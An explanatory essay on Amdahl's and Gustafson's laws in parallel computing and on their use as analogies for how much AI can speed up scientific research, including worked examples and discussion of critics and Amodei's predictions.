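# Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law as analogies for AI-accelerated science

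## The two laws in parallel computing

Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law are formulas from parallel computing, in which many processors work on one program at the same time. Both relate the number of processors to the speedup, which is the old time for a piece of work divided by the new time. Under Amdahl's law, named after the IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl, if a tenth of a job cannot go any faster, the whole job can never go more than ten times faster, however many processors work on the rest. Gustafson's law, which goes back to a 1988 result by John Gustafson and two colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, applies when people use added processors to do a larger job in the same time. In that case, the speedup keeps growing with the number of processors.

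Writers on AI now use both laws to argue about how much AI can accelerate scientific research. People in computing have long misread the two laws, often because the term "serial fraction" is used for two different quantities.

### Deriving Amdahl's formula

An ordinary program is a sequence of instructions carried out by one processor, while a parallel program divides its instructions among several processors that work at the same time. Some instructions have to wait for the results of others. Denning (1988), in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, gives the example that a machine cannot add two numbers until it has computed both of them. The longest chain of dependent steps sets the shortest possible running time. Practical programs also have to read in their parameters, load themselves into the machine, gather the results and draw the displays, and much of that happens one step after another.

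Suppose a program takes one hour on one processor. Let s be the serial fraction, the share of that hour taken by the part that gets no faster. The rest of the hour, 1 − s, goes to work that splits evenly among any number of processors. On N processors the serial part still takes s hours, and the parallel part takes (1 − s)/N hours. Dividing the old time by the new time gives Amdahl's formula:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

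As N grows, the term (1 − s)/N shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/s. With s = 0.1, ten processors give a speedup of 5.3x, a hundred give 9.2x, and a million give just under 10x. Computer scientists call this the fixed-size speedup because the job stays the same size as processors are added.

The same arithmetic applies to any improvement that affects only part of a job, because the derivation doesn't depend on processors. In *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, Hill and Marty (2017) consider a program that spends 75 percent of its time in one function. Even if that function became infinitely fast, the program would run at most four times faster. In *Uses and Abuses of Amdahl's Law*, Krishnaprasad (2001) applies the formula to a 100-second task that spends 40 seconds on multiplication. A better multiplier cannot raise the speedup above 1.67x, because the other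 60 seconds of work remain.

### What Amdahl argued in 1967

Amdahl's law comes from *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, a three-page paper with no equations that Amdahl wrote for a conference in Atlantic City in April 1967. He was arguing against people who had maintained for over a decade that the single computer had reached its limits and that real advances could come only from connecting many computers. As evidence, he noted that "data management housekeeping", roughly the work of organising data as opposed to calculating with them, had accounted for 40 percent of the executed instructions in production runs, and that this share had barely moved in ten years. He thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve that share but very probably could not cut it to a third. Housekeeping also seemed to him sequential by nature, so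 he put the limit at five to seven times the sequential rate. Halving 40 percent leaves 20 percent, which limits the speedup to 5x, and cutting it to a third leaves about 13 percent, which limits it to 7.5x.

Amdahl also argued that physical problems fit poorly on a rigid grid of processors, because they have irregular boundaries and uneven interiors, and different effects spread through them at different speeds. He estimated that these irregularities would make a parallel machine three to ten times slower than it would be on a simplified version of the same problem. He concluded that effort spent on very high parallel processing rates is wasted unless sequential rates improve by nearly as much.

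Amdahl's talk included the algebra, according to an obituary by a colleague, HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl a personal tribute* (2015). He was debating Daniel Slotnick over the ILLIAC IV, a machine planned with 256 processors and first designed around 64. From his experience with IBM's System/360, he guessed that the operating system would take 25 to 45 percent of the processor cycles. He showed slides with the standard engineering formula for a process that runs at two speeds, and concluded that 64 processors would yield a speedup of two to four. The formula gives 2.2x for s = 0.45 and 3.8x for s = 0.25. Three years later Willis Ware repeated the algebra in a RAND Corporation report and called it "Amdahl's law". Amdahl himself did not publish the original formula until an autobiographical article, Amdahl (2013).

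Accounts differ on how hostile Amdahl was to parallel machines in general, despite his reputation as an opponent of them. According to a recollection in the obituary, he was chagrined by that reputation, had never meant his argument to apply to machines whose processors each have their own memory and instructions, and came to support such machines. Marty, who met him shortly after 2008, remembers him as displeased with the industry's turn to chips with several processors.

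The arithmetic in the 1967 argument holds for any s, but the ceiling of five to seven came from the 40 percent measured in programs of the 1960s. Programs with a much smaller serial fraction would have a much higher ceiling. For twenty years, few people expected to find such programs. Sun and Chen (2010) recall in *Reevaluating Amdahl's law in the multicore era* that worried mainstream manufacturers built parallel machines with only two to eight processors and left machines with hundreds or thousands to startups.

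### The Sandia result

In 1985 Alan Karp of IBM, who had just heard talks about machines with thousands of processors, offered $100 to the first person who could show a speedup of at least 200 on real scientific programs. Under Amdahl's law, a program with a serial fraction of half a percent has a maximum speedup of 200. Karp required the same problem to run on one processor and on many, and the single processor had to use the best sequential program and have enough memory. Gordon Bell, then at the US National Science Foundation, added an annual prize. Dongarra, Karp and Kennedy write in *The Gordon Bell Awards for 1987* that the judges of the first round expected a winning speedup of 50 or less.

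The winners had a machine with 1,024 processors, each with half a megabyte of memory. Their three programs computed the bending of a loaded beam, a wave running into barriers, and an unstable flow of gas. Gustafson, Montry and Benner (1988), in *Development of Parallel Methods For a 1024-Processor Hypercube*, ran these programs in two ways. The wave program shows the difference between them best.

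On one processor, a wave simulation on a grid of 192 by 192 points took 12,780 seconds, about three and a half hours. Spread over all 1,024 processors, the same simulation took 20.0 seconds, a speedup of 637. A perfect division of the work would have brought it down to 12.5 seconds. More than half of the missing 7.5 seconds went to an effect that has little to do with serial work in Amdahl's sense: each processor now held a patch of only 6 by 6 points, and the program's loops ran less efficiently on such small patches. Across the three programs the team measured fixed-size speedups of 502 to 637, which in Amdahl's formula corresponds to serial fractions of 0.1 to 0.06 percent. (The figures in the prize entry were 452, 519 and 637.)

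These fixed-size results won both the prize and Karp's $100. They are consistent with Amdahl's law, but they overturned the belief that several percent of the work in a practical program must be serial.

The team then made the problem larger, as it thought a working engineer would do with such a machine. Each processor kept a full patch of 192 by 192 points, so the whole grid measured 6,144 by 6,144. This run did 1,024 times as much calculation as the small simulation on one processor, but took only 44 seconds longer, 12,824 seconds instead of 12,780. Multiplying 1,024 by 12,780/12,824 gives a speedup of 1,020. The beam program took 1,614 seconds for the small problem and 1,619 for the large one, a speedup of 1,021. The gas program took 28,039 and 28,258 seconds, a speedup of 1,016.

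No single processor ran the large jobs, because none had enough memory. The large wave problem needed 340 megabytes for its data alone. The team used the measured time that the 1,024 processors spent idle or passing messages to calculate how long one processor with enough memory would have taken. Dongarra and colleagues accepted the method, noting that its predictions had been accurate to within a few percent.

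In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) wrote that hardly anyone outside academic research runs a problem of fixed size on more and more processors. People who get a more powerful machine refine the grid or add time steps until the program again takes as long as they are willing to wait. He therefore considered it more realistic to hold run time fixed rather than problem size. To a first approximation, the time spent on the serial part (loading the program, starting up, and reading and writing data) does not grow with the problem.

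The formula follows in two steps. Measure the run on the parallel machine and set its length to 1. Let s' be the share of that time during which the serial part runs, so that the parallel part fills the remaining 1 − s'. A single processor would need the same s' for the serial part, but N times as long for the parallel part, because it would have to do the work of all N processors by itself. Its total time would be s' + (1 − s')N. Since the parallel run took time 1, this is also the ratio of the two times:

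scaled speedup = s' + (1 − s')N

Gustafson credited the formula to his Sandia colleague E. Barsis, and some authors call it the Gustafson-Barsis law. Scaled speedup falls slowly and linearly as s' rises. At N = 1,024, it is 1,014 with one percent of serial time and 983 with four percent. Amdahl's formula gives a much steeper curve, with speedups at the same N of 91 for s = 1 percent and 24 for s = 4 percent. Gustafson reported that his three programs had serial fractions of 0.4 to 0.8 percent and had reached speedups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016. He asked how this was possible when Amdahl's argument would predict otherwise.

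### Two fractions under one name

Denning reports that within days of the award, major newspapers ran stories about a breakthrough in supercomputing, and even the journal *Science* joined in. The articles suggested that someone had disproved a basic law of computing and taken the research community by surprise. Denning disputed both points in his column that May. He wrote that many researchers were already close to similar results, and that both fixed-size and scaled speedup follow from Amdahl's law once one specifies how problem size depends on the number of processors. His example was a program whose speedup can never exceed Karp's limit of 200 at fixed size. If the problem grows with the machine, the same program has a scaled speedup of N/1.005 on N processors, or about 1,019 on 1,024 processors.

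Shi's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (1996) traced the confusion to two different definitions of the serial fraction. Amdahl's formula uses the serial share of the time on one processor, whereas Gustafson reported the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, where N processors have already shortened the parallel part. In Shi's example, a program runs for ten seconds on ten processors, with six seconds serial and four parallel, so Gustafson's fraction, s', is 0.6. One processor would need 6 + 4 × 10 = 46 seconds, so the speedup is 46/10 = 4.6. Amdahl's formula gives the same speedup when the serial fraction is 6/46, or about 0.13, which is the serial share of the 46 seconds. The laws seem to contradict each other only if s' is put into Amdahl's formula, which then gives 1.6.

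The general conversion divides the serial time by the whole one-processor time:

s = s' / (s' + (1 − s')N)

With s' = 0.004 and N = 1,024 for the Sandia machine, Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 0.004 + 0.996 × 1,024 = 1,019.9. On one processor, the same enlarged job would have a serial fraction of 0.004/1,019.9, or about 0.0000039. Amdahl's formula gives the same speedup when it uses that fraction. Krishnaprasad also shows the mistake of using 0.004 in Amdahl's formula, which gives a speedup of only 201.

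Karbowski (2008), in *Amdahl's and Gustafson-Barsis laws revisited*, reaches the same identity without any conversion. The serial time T_s is the same on any number of processors, so the time on N processors is T_N = T_s + (T_1 − T_s)/N, where T_1 is the time on one. Solving for T_1 and dividing by T_N gives N − (N − 1)s', where s' = T_s/T_N. This is Gustafson's formula with its terms reordered. Karbowski rejects the popular claim that one law overthrows the other.

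Some later criticism of Gustafson's law goes too far. *Re-evaluating scaling methods for distributed parallel systems* (2020) describes the law as simply a misinterpretation of the fraction in Amdahl's law. That is a fair description of the comparison in Gustafson's note, which set a fraction from the parallel machine against a curve for fractions from a single processor. But his formula is correct for the fraction it uses, and his observation that people enlarge their problems does not depend on that mistake.

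The two formulas must therefore agree for any one run. Their forecasts of the speedup from adding processors differ because they hold different things fixed. For a job that is 10 percent serial on one processor, Amdahl's law keeps the job the same size, while Gustafson's law increases the parallel part N-fold so that the run on N processors takes as long as the original did on one.

| Processors | Same job: speedup | Same job: serial share of the run (s') | Enlarged job: scaled speedup | Enlarged job: serial share on one processor (s) |
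|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% | 9.1 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 92% | 90.1 | 0.11% |
| 1,024 | 9.9 | 99% | 921.7 | 0.011% |

The two speedups in the bottom row, which Sun and Chen use as their example, seem to contradict each other, but they apply to jobs of different sizes. With the same job, the user gets the answer almost ten times sooner, and 99 percent of the remaining wait is serial. With the enlarged job, the answer arrives no sooner than before. The speedup of 921.7 compares that wait with the much longer one that a single processor would have needed for the enlarged job, which nobody would have accepted. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) likewise explains that Amdahl keeps the split between serial and parallel work fixed as the machine grows, while Gustafson lets it change.

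There are also cases in between. Sun and Chen set out a more general formula, which Sun had developed earlier with a colleague named Ni. In the notation used here, with G for the factor by which the parallel work grows, it is:

speedup = (s + (1 − s)G) / (s + (1 − s)G/N)

Setting G = 1 gives Amdahl's formula, and setting G = N gives Gustafson's. Suppose s is 0.1 and N is 100. A user who makes the parallel part ten times larger (G = 10) gets a speedup of 48 on the new job, and the run takes a fifth of the old time. Sun and Ni considered users who fill all their memory. In matrix multiplication, a hundred times as much memory allows a thousand times as much calculation, so G is 1,000. The speedup is then 99, and the run takes nine times as long as the original.

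### When a larger problem helps

The scaled speedup keeps growing only if the parallel work grows faster than the serial work. Karbowski shows that the serial part can also grow. If it grows in proportion to the size of the problem while the parallel part grows with the square of that size, the serial fraction still tends to zero and the speedup approaches N. If both parts grow at the same rate, the serial fraction s stays constant, and the speedup limit remains 1/s however large the problem becomes.

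Denning did not expect this treatment to suit every problem. It suits simulations on a grid because each point exchanges data only with its neighbours, however large the grid becomes. He contrasted these simulations with a program that analyses an image in two phases. In the first phase, each processor finds the contours in its own piece of the image, and all the processors stay busy. In the second, the program joins contours across pieces, and processors whose pieces contain few features sit idle.

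He also warned against confusing the amount of work with the size of the problem. An algorithm that needs n² operations for a problem of size n needs four times as many processors to handle a problem twice as large in the same time. At Sandia, 1,024 times the work produced a wave grid 32 times finer in each direction. Even that slightly overstates the gain, because a finer grid requires shorter time steps and the team had kept the number of steps constant. The large run therefore covered only a thirty-second of the physical time that the small one did. Covering the same physical time would have taken about 32 times as many steps and hours.

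Gustafson later conceded the point, writing that the old advice to make the problem larger might be so simplistic as to be fallacious. The Sandia runs had fixed the amount of data per processor, not the run time. With 1,024 processors, a user of the wave program who wanted to simulate the same span of physical time in the same run time could refine the grid about tenfold in each direction, because the total work grows with the cube of the resolution.

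Computer makers have since built for both kinds of user. Sun and Chen credit Gustafson's law with turning designers towards very large machines, and cite Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos with 25,200 processors. For ordinary computers, Hill and Marty note that a MacBook Pro had two processor cores in 2006 and only four in 2017, which they attribute partly to power consumption. They had analysed multicore chips with Amdahl's formula in 2008. Sun and Chen objected that the analysis, while correct, applies only if users do not ask for more computing when more is available.

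### Speedups greater than the number of processors

Under either formula, N processors can make a job at most N times faster. Experimenters have nonetheless reported higher figures, called superlinear speedup. Some of these figures come from an unfair comparison. Krishnaprasad gives the example of selection sort, a simple method whose number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length. If a long list is cut into K pieces, K processors sort one piece each, and the results are merged, the speedup is about K². But cutting and merging is a better way to sort, and one processor could use it too. The speedup over one processor that does so is K. Shi holds that either law can be used only if the serial and parallel programs take the same number of steps for the same input.

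Gustafson later described two sources of superlinear speedup that do not depend on a poor serial program. One is that when many processors share a problem, each one's portion may fit into its small fast memory instead of its larger slow memory. The other is a shift in the mix of tasks. In *The Design of a Scalable, Fixed-Time Computer Benchmark*, Gustafson, Rover and colleagues built a test of computer speed in which the run time stays fixed and the problem grows, and remarked that it could demonstrate a new source of superlinear speedup.

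Gustafson tested the idea with a program that calculates how light spreads among the surfaces inside a box, and gave it one minute to run. The program first sets up a system of equations, which takes work proportional to the square of the problem's size, and then solves it, which takes work proportional to the cube. Each processor performed 0.06 million arithmetic operations per second during setup and 0.12 million during solving. On one processor, setup took 60 percent of the minute. Four processors could handle a larger problem in the same time, and in a larger problem solving takes up most of the time. Because more of the minute went to solving, which ran at the higher rate, the overall rate rose from 0.067 to 0.279 million operations per second, a factor of 4.16. This exceeded the number of processors even though setup ran only 3.9 times as fast, solving ran only 3.7 times as fast, and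 the remaining tasks slowed down.

Gustafson explained the effect with the example of moving a piano. In half an hour, one person might push it a few feet, while two people might lift it onto a waiting truck and drive it twenty miles. Adding the second person increases the distance moved more than a thousandfold, even though two people can push a piano at most about twice as fast as one.

The result depends on how one defines speedup. Gustafson compared rates (operations per second or miles per half hour) on two jobs with different mixes of tasks. If he had timed the same job on one processor and on four, the speedup would have been less than four, because every part of the job ran less than four times as fast.

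## The argument that slow steps cap AI-accelerated science

Writers on AI who apply Amdahl's law to research treat a research project as the program and AI labour as the processors. Reading the literature, proposing hypotheses, writing code and analysing data correspond to the parallel part, because more AI labour can shorten them. Experiments, clinical trials and review correspond to the serial part.

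Human judgement can also be the serial part. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) breaks a task into small decisions, some of which are novel because an AI agent's prior knowledge does not cover them. A person has to make the novel decisions, and Liang compares their share of the task to Amdahl's serial fraction. In this model, better agents reduce the human effort needed for a task of a given size, but doubling the size of the task still doubles that effort.

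### Four premises and a conclusion

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A discovery needs a fixed list of steps, each in a fixed amount.
2. AI leaves some of these steps no faster.
3. The steps follow one another without overlap.
4. The shares of time measured before AI are the right weights for the steps.

If the slow steps took a share s of the project's time before AI, AI can make the project at most 1/s times faster.

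The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts all four premises must accept the conclusion. For example, a project might once have taken 100 weeks, 20 of them spent on slow steps. With AI, the project still contains the same slow steps, which still take 20 weeks and cannot run in parallel. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would take 20 weeks, so the speedup could be at most 100/20, or fivefold.

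Someone who expects a larger speedup therefore has to deny at least one premise:

- Denying the fixed list means holding that researchers with AI could reach the same discovery by fewer or different steps, for example by choosing drug candidates so well that one trial does the work of three.
- Denying that some steps get no faster means holding that AI will shorten every step, including those in the animal house and the regulator's office.
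- Denying that the steps follow one another means holding that some can run at the same time, so that two six-month experiments take six months together.
- Denying the old weights means holding that the slow steps will take more or less time in future than they did when someone measured them.

The argument assumes that research steps happen one after another. Where that is false, AI won't always speed up research more than the argument predicts. If a team already analyses last year's data while this year's mice grow, faster analysis may not finish the project any sooner.

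### How the cap depends on the slow share

The table gives the speedup of a whole project for four values of s. The last column is the cap, which a project would reach only if AI did all the other work instantly.

| Share of time in slow steps (s) | Everything else 10x faster | Everything else 100x faster | Cap (1/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 1.98x | 2x |
| 20% | 3.6x | 4.8x | 5x |
| 5% | 6.9x | 16.8x | 20x |
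| 1% | 9.2x | 50.3x | 100x |

When slow steps take half the time, speeding up the rest tenfold achieves nine-tenths of the cap, so even much faster AI adds little. When they take 1 percent, the same acceleration achieves less than a tenth of the cap, and the speed of the AI matters far more than the slow steps do. If slow steps take a fraction s of the time, AI has to speed up the rest by a factor of (1 − s)/s to reach half the cap, which is fourfold for a cap of 5x and 99-fold for a cap of 100x.

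Removing a slow step raises the cap. Imagine a 100-week project with 50 weeks of desk work, 25 of animal experiments, 15 of waiting for approvals and 10 of peer review. If AI reduces the desk work to almost nothing, 50 weeks remain and the speedup is 2x. If the laboratory can then drop the animal experiments, 25 weeks remain and the speedup is 4x. Removing the wait for approvals as well would leave 10 weeks, a speedup of 10x. Each change saves fewer weeks than the one before, yet the last one multiplies the speed by 2.5 and the others only by 2. Removing a step gives a larger speedup when other steps are already gone. Without AI, dropping the animal experiments would have shortened the project only from 100 weeks to 75, a speedup of 1.33x.

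Amdahl's and Gustafson's fractions can be confused here too. If slow steps take 20 percent of a 100-week project (s = 20 percent) and everything else becomes ten times faster, the project takes 28 weeks, and the slow steps take 20 of them, or 71 percent. A laboratory that measured this share after adopting AI and put it into Amdahl's formula would get a cap of 1.4x. That cap applies only to the speedup still available, from 28 weeks to 20. Multiplying it by the 3.6x already achieved gives the original cap of 5x.

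### The shares that critics suppose

Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies Amdahl's law to biomedical research. The essay responds to two papers in *Nature* about AI systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and Robin from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse. In hours, these systems can do reading, hypothesis generation and data interpretation that would take a research team weeks or months. Blekhman argues that if literature review and hypothesis generation take 5 percent of a project's timeline, making them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5 percent. The slow share s is then 95 percent, and the overall speedup is 1.05x. FutureHouse's later system Kosmos does six months of research in a day, by its early users' estimates. That is about 180 times faster, but with the same shares the overall speedup would still be 1.05x.

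According to Blekhman, most of the time in research goes to waiting. A successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and most proposals need years of revision and resubmission. Breeding a mouse colony with the right genotype takes many months. Ethics approvals and data agreements between universities also take months, and journal revisions can take years.

This list supports the claim that biomedical projects contain long waits, but it does not establish the 5 percent, which Blekhman introduces with an "if". Amdahl's 40 percent for housekeeping, by contrast, came from production runs. Some of the waits also overlap with other work. A laboratory can apply for its next grant while it runs its current project, so a 15-month wait for money does not necessarily add 15 months to every project.

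Blekhman's best example is a San Francisco startup called Capable, which announced a laboratory that can go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six modules in its platform is for AI drug design. To shorten the other steps, the company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and put veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speedup came from these changes and not from the AI. That may be too strong, because when steps happen in sequence, shortening one increases the overall speedup gained from shortening another. But the example shows that some steps are slow because of how institutions organise them. Blekhman therefore wants funders to decide on proposals within four weeks and journals to review and publish within two. The essay's cap on what AI can do thus assumes that the rest of the process stays the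 same.

Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, extends the argument to other fields. Duraisamy, who works on turbulence, sorts what holds research back into five kinds:

- deep intelligence, such as theory and creative leaps
- routine labour, such as cleaning data and writing simple code
- experiments and data
- infrastructure and capital
- verification and regulation

AI mainly speeds up intellectual work and routine labour, and parts of experiments and verification. If AI makes 40 percent of the work 90 times faster, the whole project goes 1.65 times faster. For commercial aviation, where companies have to build prototypes, convince regulators and replace fleets, Duraisamy supposes that AI can address perhaps 30 percent of the bottleneck, which caps the speedup at 1/0.7, or about 1.4x. For pure mathematics, Duraisamy supposes a share of 90 percent, which raises the cap to 10x.

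These percentages are guesses, which Duraisamy presents as a simple way to start thinking about the problem. Duraisamy also concedes that the kinds of bottleneck depend on one another and that their proportions could change once AI crosses some threshold. Such a list may also be incomplete. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task and leave people with the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. If he is right, shares based on a list of named tasks would understate the slow part.

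### Two common misuses

People often estimate speedups in calendar time from shares of working hours, which leave out waiting. In *AI accelerating scientific discovery*, Meyer recalls laboratory work that took two days of thinking for each hour on the equipment, a ratio of 16 to 1 in working hours. If AI took over the thinking, the speedup would seem to be capped at 17x. But Meyer adds that a badly chosen experiment wasted two days or more, depending on where the boss was. Suppose each round also included three days of waiting for the boss. Those days would not be recorded as work, and AI would not remove them. A round would shrink from about five days to about three, a speedup of 1.7x.

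The gap can be wider in biology. Suppose a one-year mouse study includes nine months for the animals to breed and age, and the team spends 900 of its 1,000 working hours at a desk. Measured in working hours, the slow share is 10 percent and the cap is 10x. Measured in calendar time, the slow share is 75 percent and the cap is 1.33x, because the study cannot take less than nine months. Working hours are still useful for estimating how many studies the team can run. If each study needs only 100 hours of human work, the same people could run ten at once, provided they had enough mice and cages.

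Economists use shares of income in much the same way. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) cites an estimate by the economist Chad Jones that automating all cognitive labour, about a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50 percent. This matches Amdahl's formula, since 1/(1 − 1/3) is 1.5. But a third of GDP is a share of income, and it doesn't measure how much of a research project's elapsed time is spent thinking.

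The other misuse is to read the cap as a forecast. Duraisamy supposes that 90 percent of the bottleneck in pure mathematics lies in intelligence and routine labour, then writes that AI could plausibly deliver a 10x acceleration and that a decade of progress in a year is in some cases a reasonable expectation. But with those shares, a 10x acceleration would require infinitely fast AI. If AI made the 90 percent ten times faster, mathematics would go 5.3 times faster, and a hundredfold acceleration would give 9.2x. Duraisamy makes the same mistake in the aviation example, first deriving 1.4x as the limit for perfect AI and then supposing that the industry achieves it. The mistake hardly matters there, because even a tenfold acceleration of the 30 percent would give 1.37x. The larger the slow share, the better the cap works as a forecast.

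### Where the premises may fail

Research seldom follows a fixed list of steps. Agrawal and colleagues divide it into four stages (question, idea, design and testing), but note that a scientist working on a design may go back and change the question. Each return can mean another round of experiments. AI that prevented some false starts would therefore remove slow steps from a project without making any of them faster.

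Their model also has no cap like Amdahl's, because it multiplies the productivities of the four stages, whereas Amdahl's formula adds their times. Agrawal and colleagues write that a bottleneck in any stage can lower scientific productivity, but when the stages are multiplied, a tenfold gain in one raises the total tenfold even if testing does not improve. For the idea stage, the multiplication is an approximation that holds only while the chance of finding a usable idea is small, and no chance can rise above 1. Still, the model shows that one can believe in bottlenecks without accepting Amdahl's cap of 1/s. Whether that cap applies depends largely on whether better ideas only reach the laboratory sooner or also make each test more likely to succeed.

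Shares of time measured before AI can also overstate the speedup, because faster work at one step can slow down the next. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied software work at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but software output did not rise by as much. With AI agents, code reviews took longer and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Checking code differs from refereeing a paper or running a trial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to science. If something similar happened there, with s at 20 percent and the rest ten times faster, a slow part that took 50 percent longer would reduce the speedup from 3.6x to 2.6x and the cap from 5x to 3.3x.

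### Amodei's tenfold estimate

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, grants in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that slow steps limit research, but he still predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. His prediction is for the years after "powerful AI" arrives, by which he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. In February 2026, Amodei was 90 percent confident that such AI would exist within ten years, cpwalker reports in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*.

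Amodei's essay lists some of the same limits as Blekhman. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so a project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot reduce. Amodei also lists missing data, the unpredictability of complex systems, legal and social constraints, and the laws of physics. In Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, the biotechnology founder Martin Borch Jensen says that AI will hit a bottleneck wherever a question needs data that researchers cannot produce at scale.

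If all four premises held, a tenfold speedup would require slow steps to take up no more than a tenth of biologists' project time today. That limit would fall to about 9 percent if AI made everything else 100 times faster. Amodei doesn't claim the share is that small, but argues that AI will change which steps research needs and how they fit together.

He thinks of AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods, and he considers it a mistake to see it only as a tool for analysing data. Over time, it might develop experiments on cells that replace experiments on animals. He also believes that biology produces about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, that together these arguably account for more than half of the field's progress, and that a shortage of ingenuity limits how often they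 are made. His evidence is that the same few people tend to make them, often with modest funding, and that many could have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them in parallel.

The CRISPR story is decent evidence that a missing idea can delay a field for decades. It is weaker evidence that biology as a whole could speed up tenfold, because a list of discoveries that could have come sooner leaves out those that had to wait for an instrument or a long experiment. Amodei calls his predictions guesses.

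Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. A simple cap on speedup could not explain the difference, since both are accelerations of at least a hundredfold. Latency, the time one project takes from start to finish, can explain it. Amodei expects an unavoidable constant delay, because researchers have to repeat experiments a certain number of times to learn what they cannot deduce, but he thinks massive parallelism is possible beyond that. One year may be too short for the necessary rounds of experiments, while ten years would leave time for them and for many projects in parallel. Gustafson similarly assumed that the serial part of a program takes constant time as the amount of work grows, so Amodei's reasoning is closer to Gustafson's law than to Amdahl's.

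Clinical trials are the hardest case for this view. Amodei attributes much of their slowness to drugs that barely work, whose small effects show up only in huge studies. He points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and thinks about a year from start to finish is feasible for a very effective drug. The vaccines are a favourable example, since the pandemic also brought exceptional funding and plenty of infections to measure them against. Amodei later suggested in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that better-designed drugs might bring trials down to one year. Teslo replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the most significant barrier to progress. Better drug design can shorten a trial only to the extent that weak drugs, rather than recruitment or paperwork, make it long.

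## What makes a step of research serial

Recruitment, paperwork and the time a drug needs to take effect can all lengthen a clinical trial, and Amdahl's formula combines them into a single number, s. But research steps are slow for at least four reasons. A step may need the result of an earlier one or depend on a slow natural process. It may require scarce equipment, samples or patients, or rules and institutions may delay it. Money, planning and reform affect these delays differently, so a value of s measured today may stay nearly constant over one year but much less so over twenty.

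### Steps that need an earlier result

A laboratory might want to find the lowest toxic dose of a compound among 1,024 possible doses, using tests that take a month each. If it tests the middle dose, then the middle of the half that remains, and so on, it needs ten tests and ten months, because each result determines the next dose. If it runs 31 tests at a time, it needs 62 tests but only two months. If it tests 1,023 doses at once, it has the answer in one month.

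A laboratory can sometimes avoid working through a chain of dependent steps one at a time by running many experiments at once, though it won't need most of the results. In the dose example, going ten times faster takes about a hundred times as many tests. Knowing the doses and their order in advance helps limit that number. If each result could lead to any of ten different experiments, preparing for every possible path through ten rounds would take more than a billion experiments.

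*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to illustrate what makes a problem serial. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many blanks independently. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so extra processors help little, even if the total calculation is the same as for a batch of easy puzzles. The hypothesis is that progress on many important problems in machine learning, including reasoning and modelling physical systems, needs more computing steps in sequence, and that more parallel computing is not enough.

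The formal definition uses a circuit built in layers, where each layer has to wait for the one before. A problem counts as parallel if a circuit can solve it with a number of layers that grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of the problem's size, and a width that grows no faster than some power of the size itself. For an input of a million items, the square of the base-2 logarithm is about 400, so a parallel method might need 400 layers where a step-by-step method needs a million. Liu and colleagues call every other problem inherently serial. Circuits for such problems can often be made shallower only by making them exponentially wider, as with the laboratory that prepares for every path.

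One physical example of a serial problem is predicting where a large number of particles will be after they have pushed and struck one another for some time. Billiard balls that bounce off walls and each other can, in principle, carry out any computation. A method that could skip ahead for every such system would therefore also be a shortcut through every computer program, and most computer scientists believe that no general shortcut exists. Similarly, the Sandia wave program's 1,024 processors shared the work within each time step, but the steps ran in order.

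The hypothesis rests on that widely held but unproven belief and concerns the hardest cases of a problem. Liu and colleagues grant that a parallel method may handle most cases that occur in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer. The hypothesis is also limited in how it applies to research, because "serial" here refers to the number of steps, not how long they take. A processor that performs a billion steps a second finishes a million dependent steps in a millisecond, while ten dependent mouse studies take years. A chain of dependent steps therefore slows research mainly when each step is slow for some other reason.

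### Natural processes, queues and rules

Cells divide, animals age and diseases progress at their own speed. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* puts biology's intrinsic timescales at hours to days, and gives this as one reason biology lacks the opportunities for cheaper and faster work that hardware projects have. A laboratory can start a hundred cultures at once, but it cannot pay to have one of them ready in an hour. It can replace the process, for example by using an organism that grows faster, or by measuring the size of a tumour after three months instead of survival after three years. But that changes the experiment, and the early measurement may be misleading.

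Scarce resources create queues, and AI can make them longer. Suppose a microscope can handle an average of ten samples a week, and samples arrive at random at an average of eight a week. By the standard formula for a simple queue, a sample spends an average of 1/(10 − 8) weeks, or half a week, waiting and being imaged. If AI helps the laboratory prepare 9.5 samples a week, the average rises to 1/(10 − 9.5), or two weeks. An increase of about 19% in samples therefore quadruples the time each one takes on average. A second microscope would remove most of the wait. Money can usually shorten such queues, but new facilities take time to build, and money can't increase the number of patients with a rare disease. Inside AI companies, the scarce resource is often computing power.

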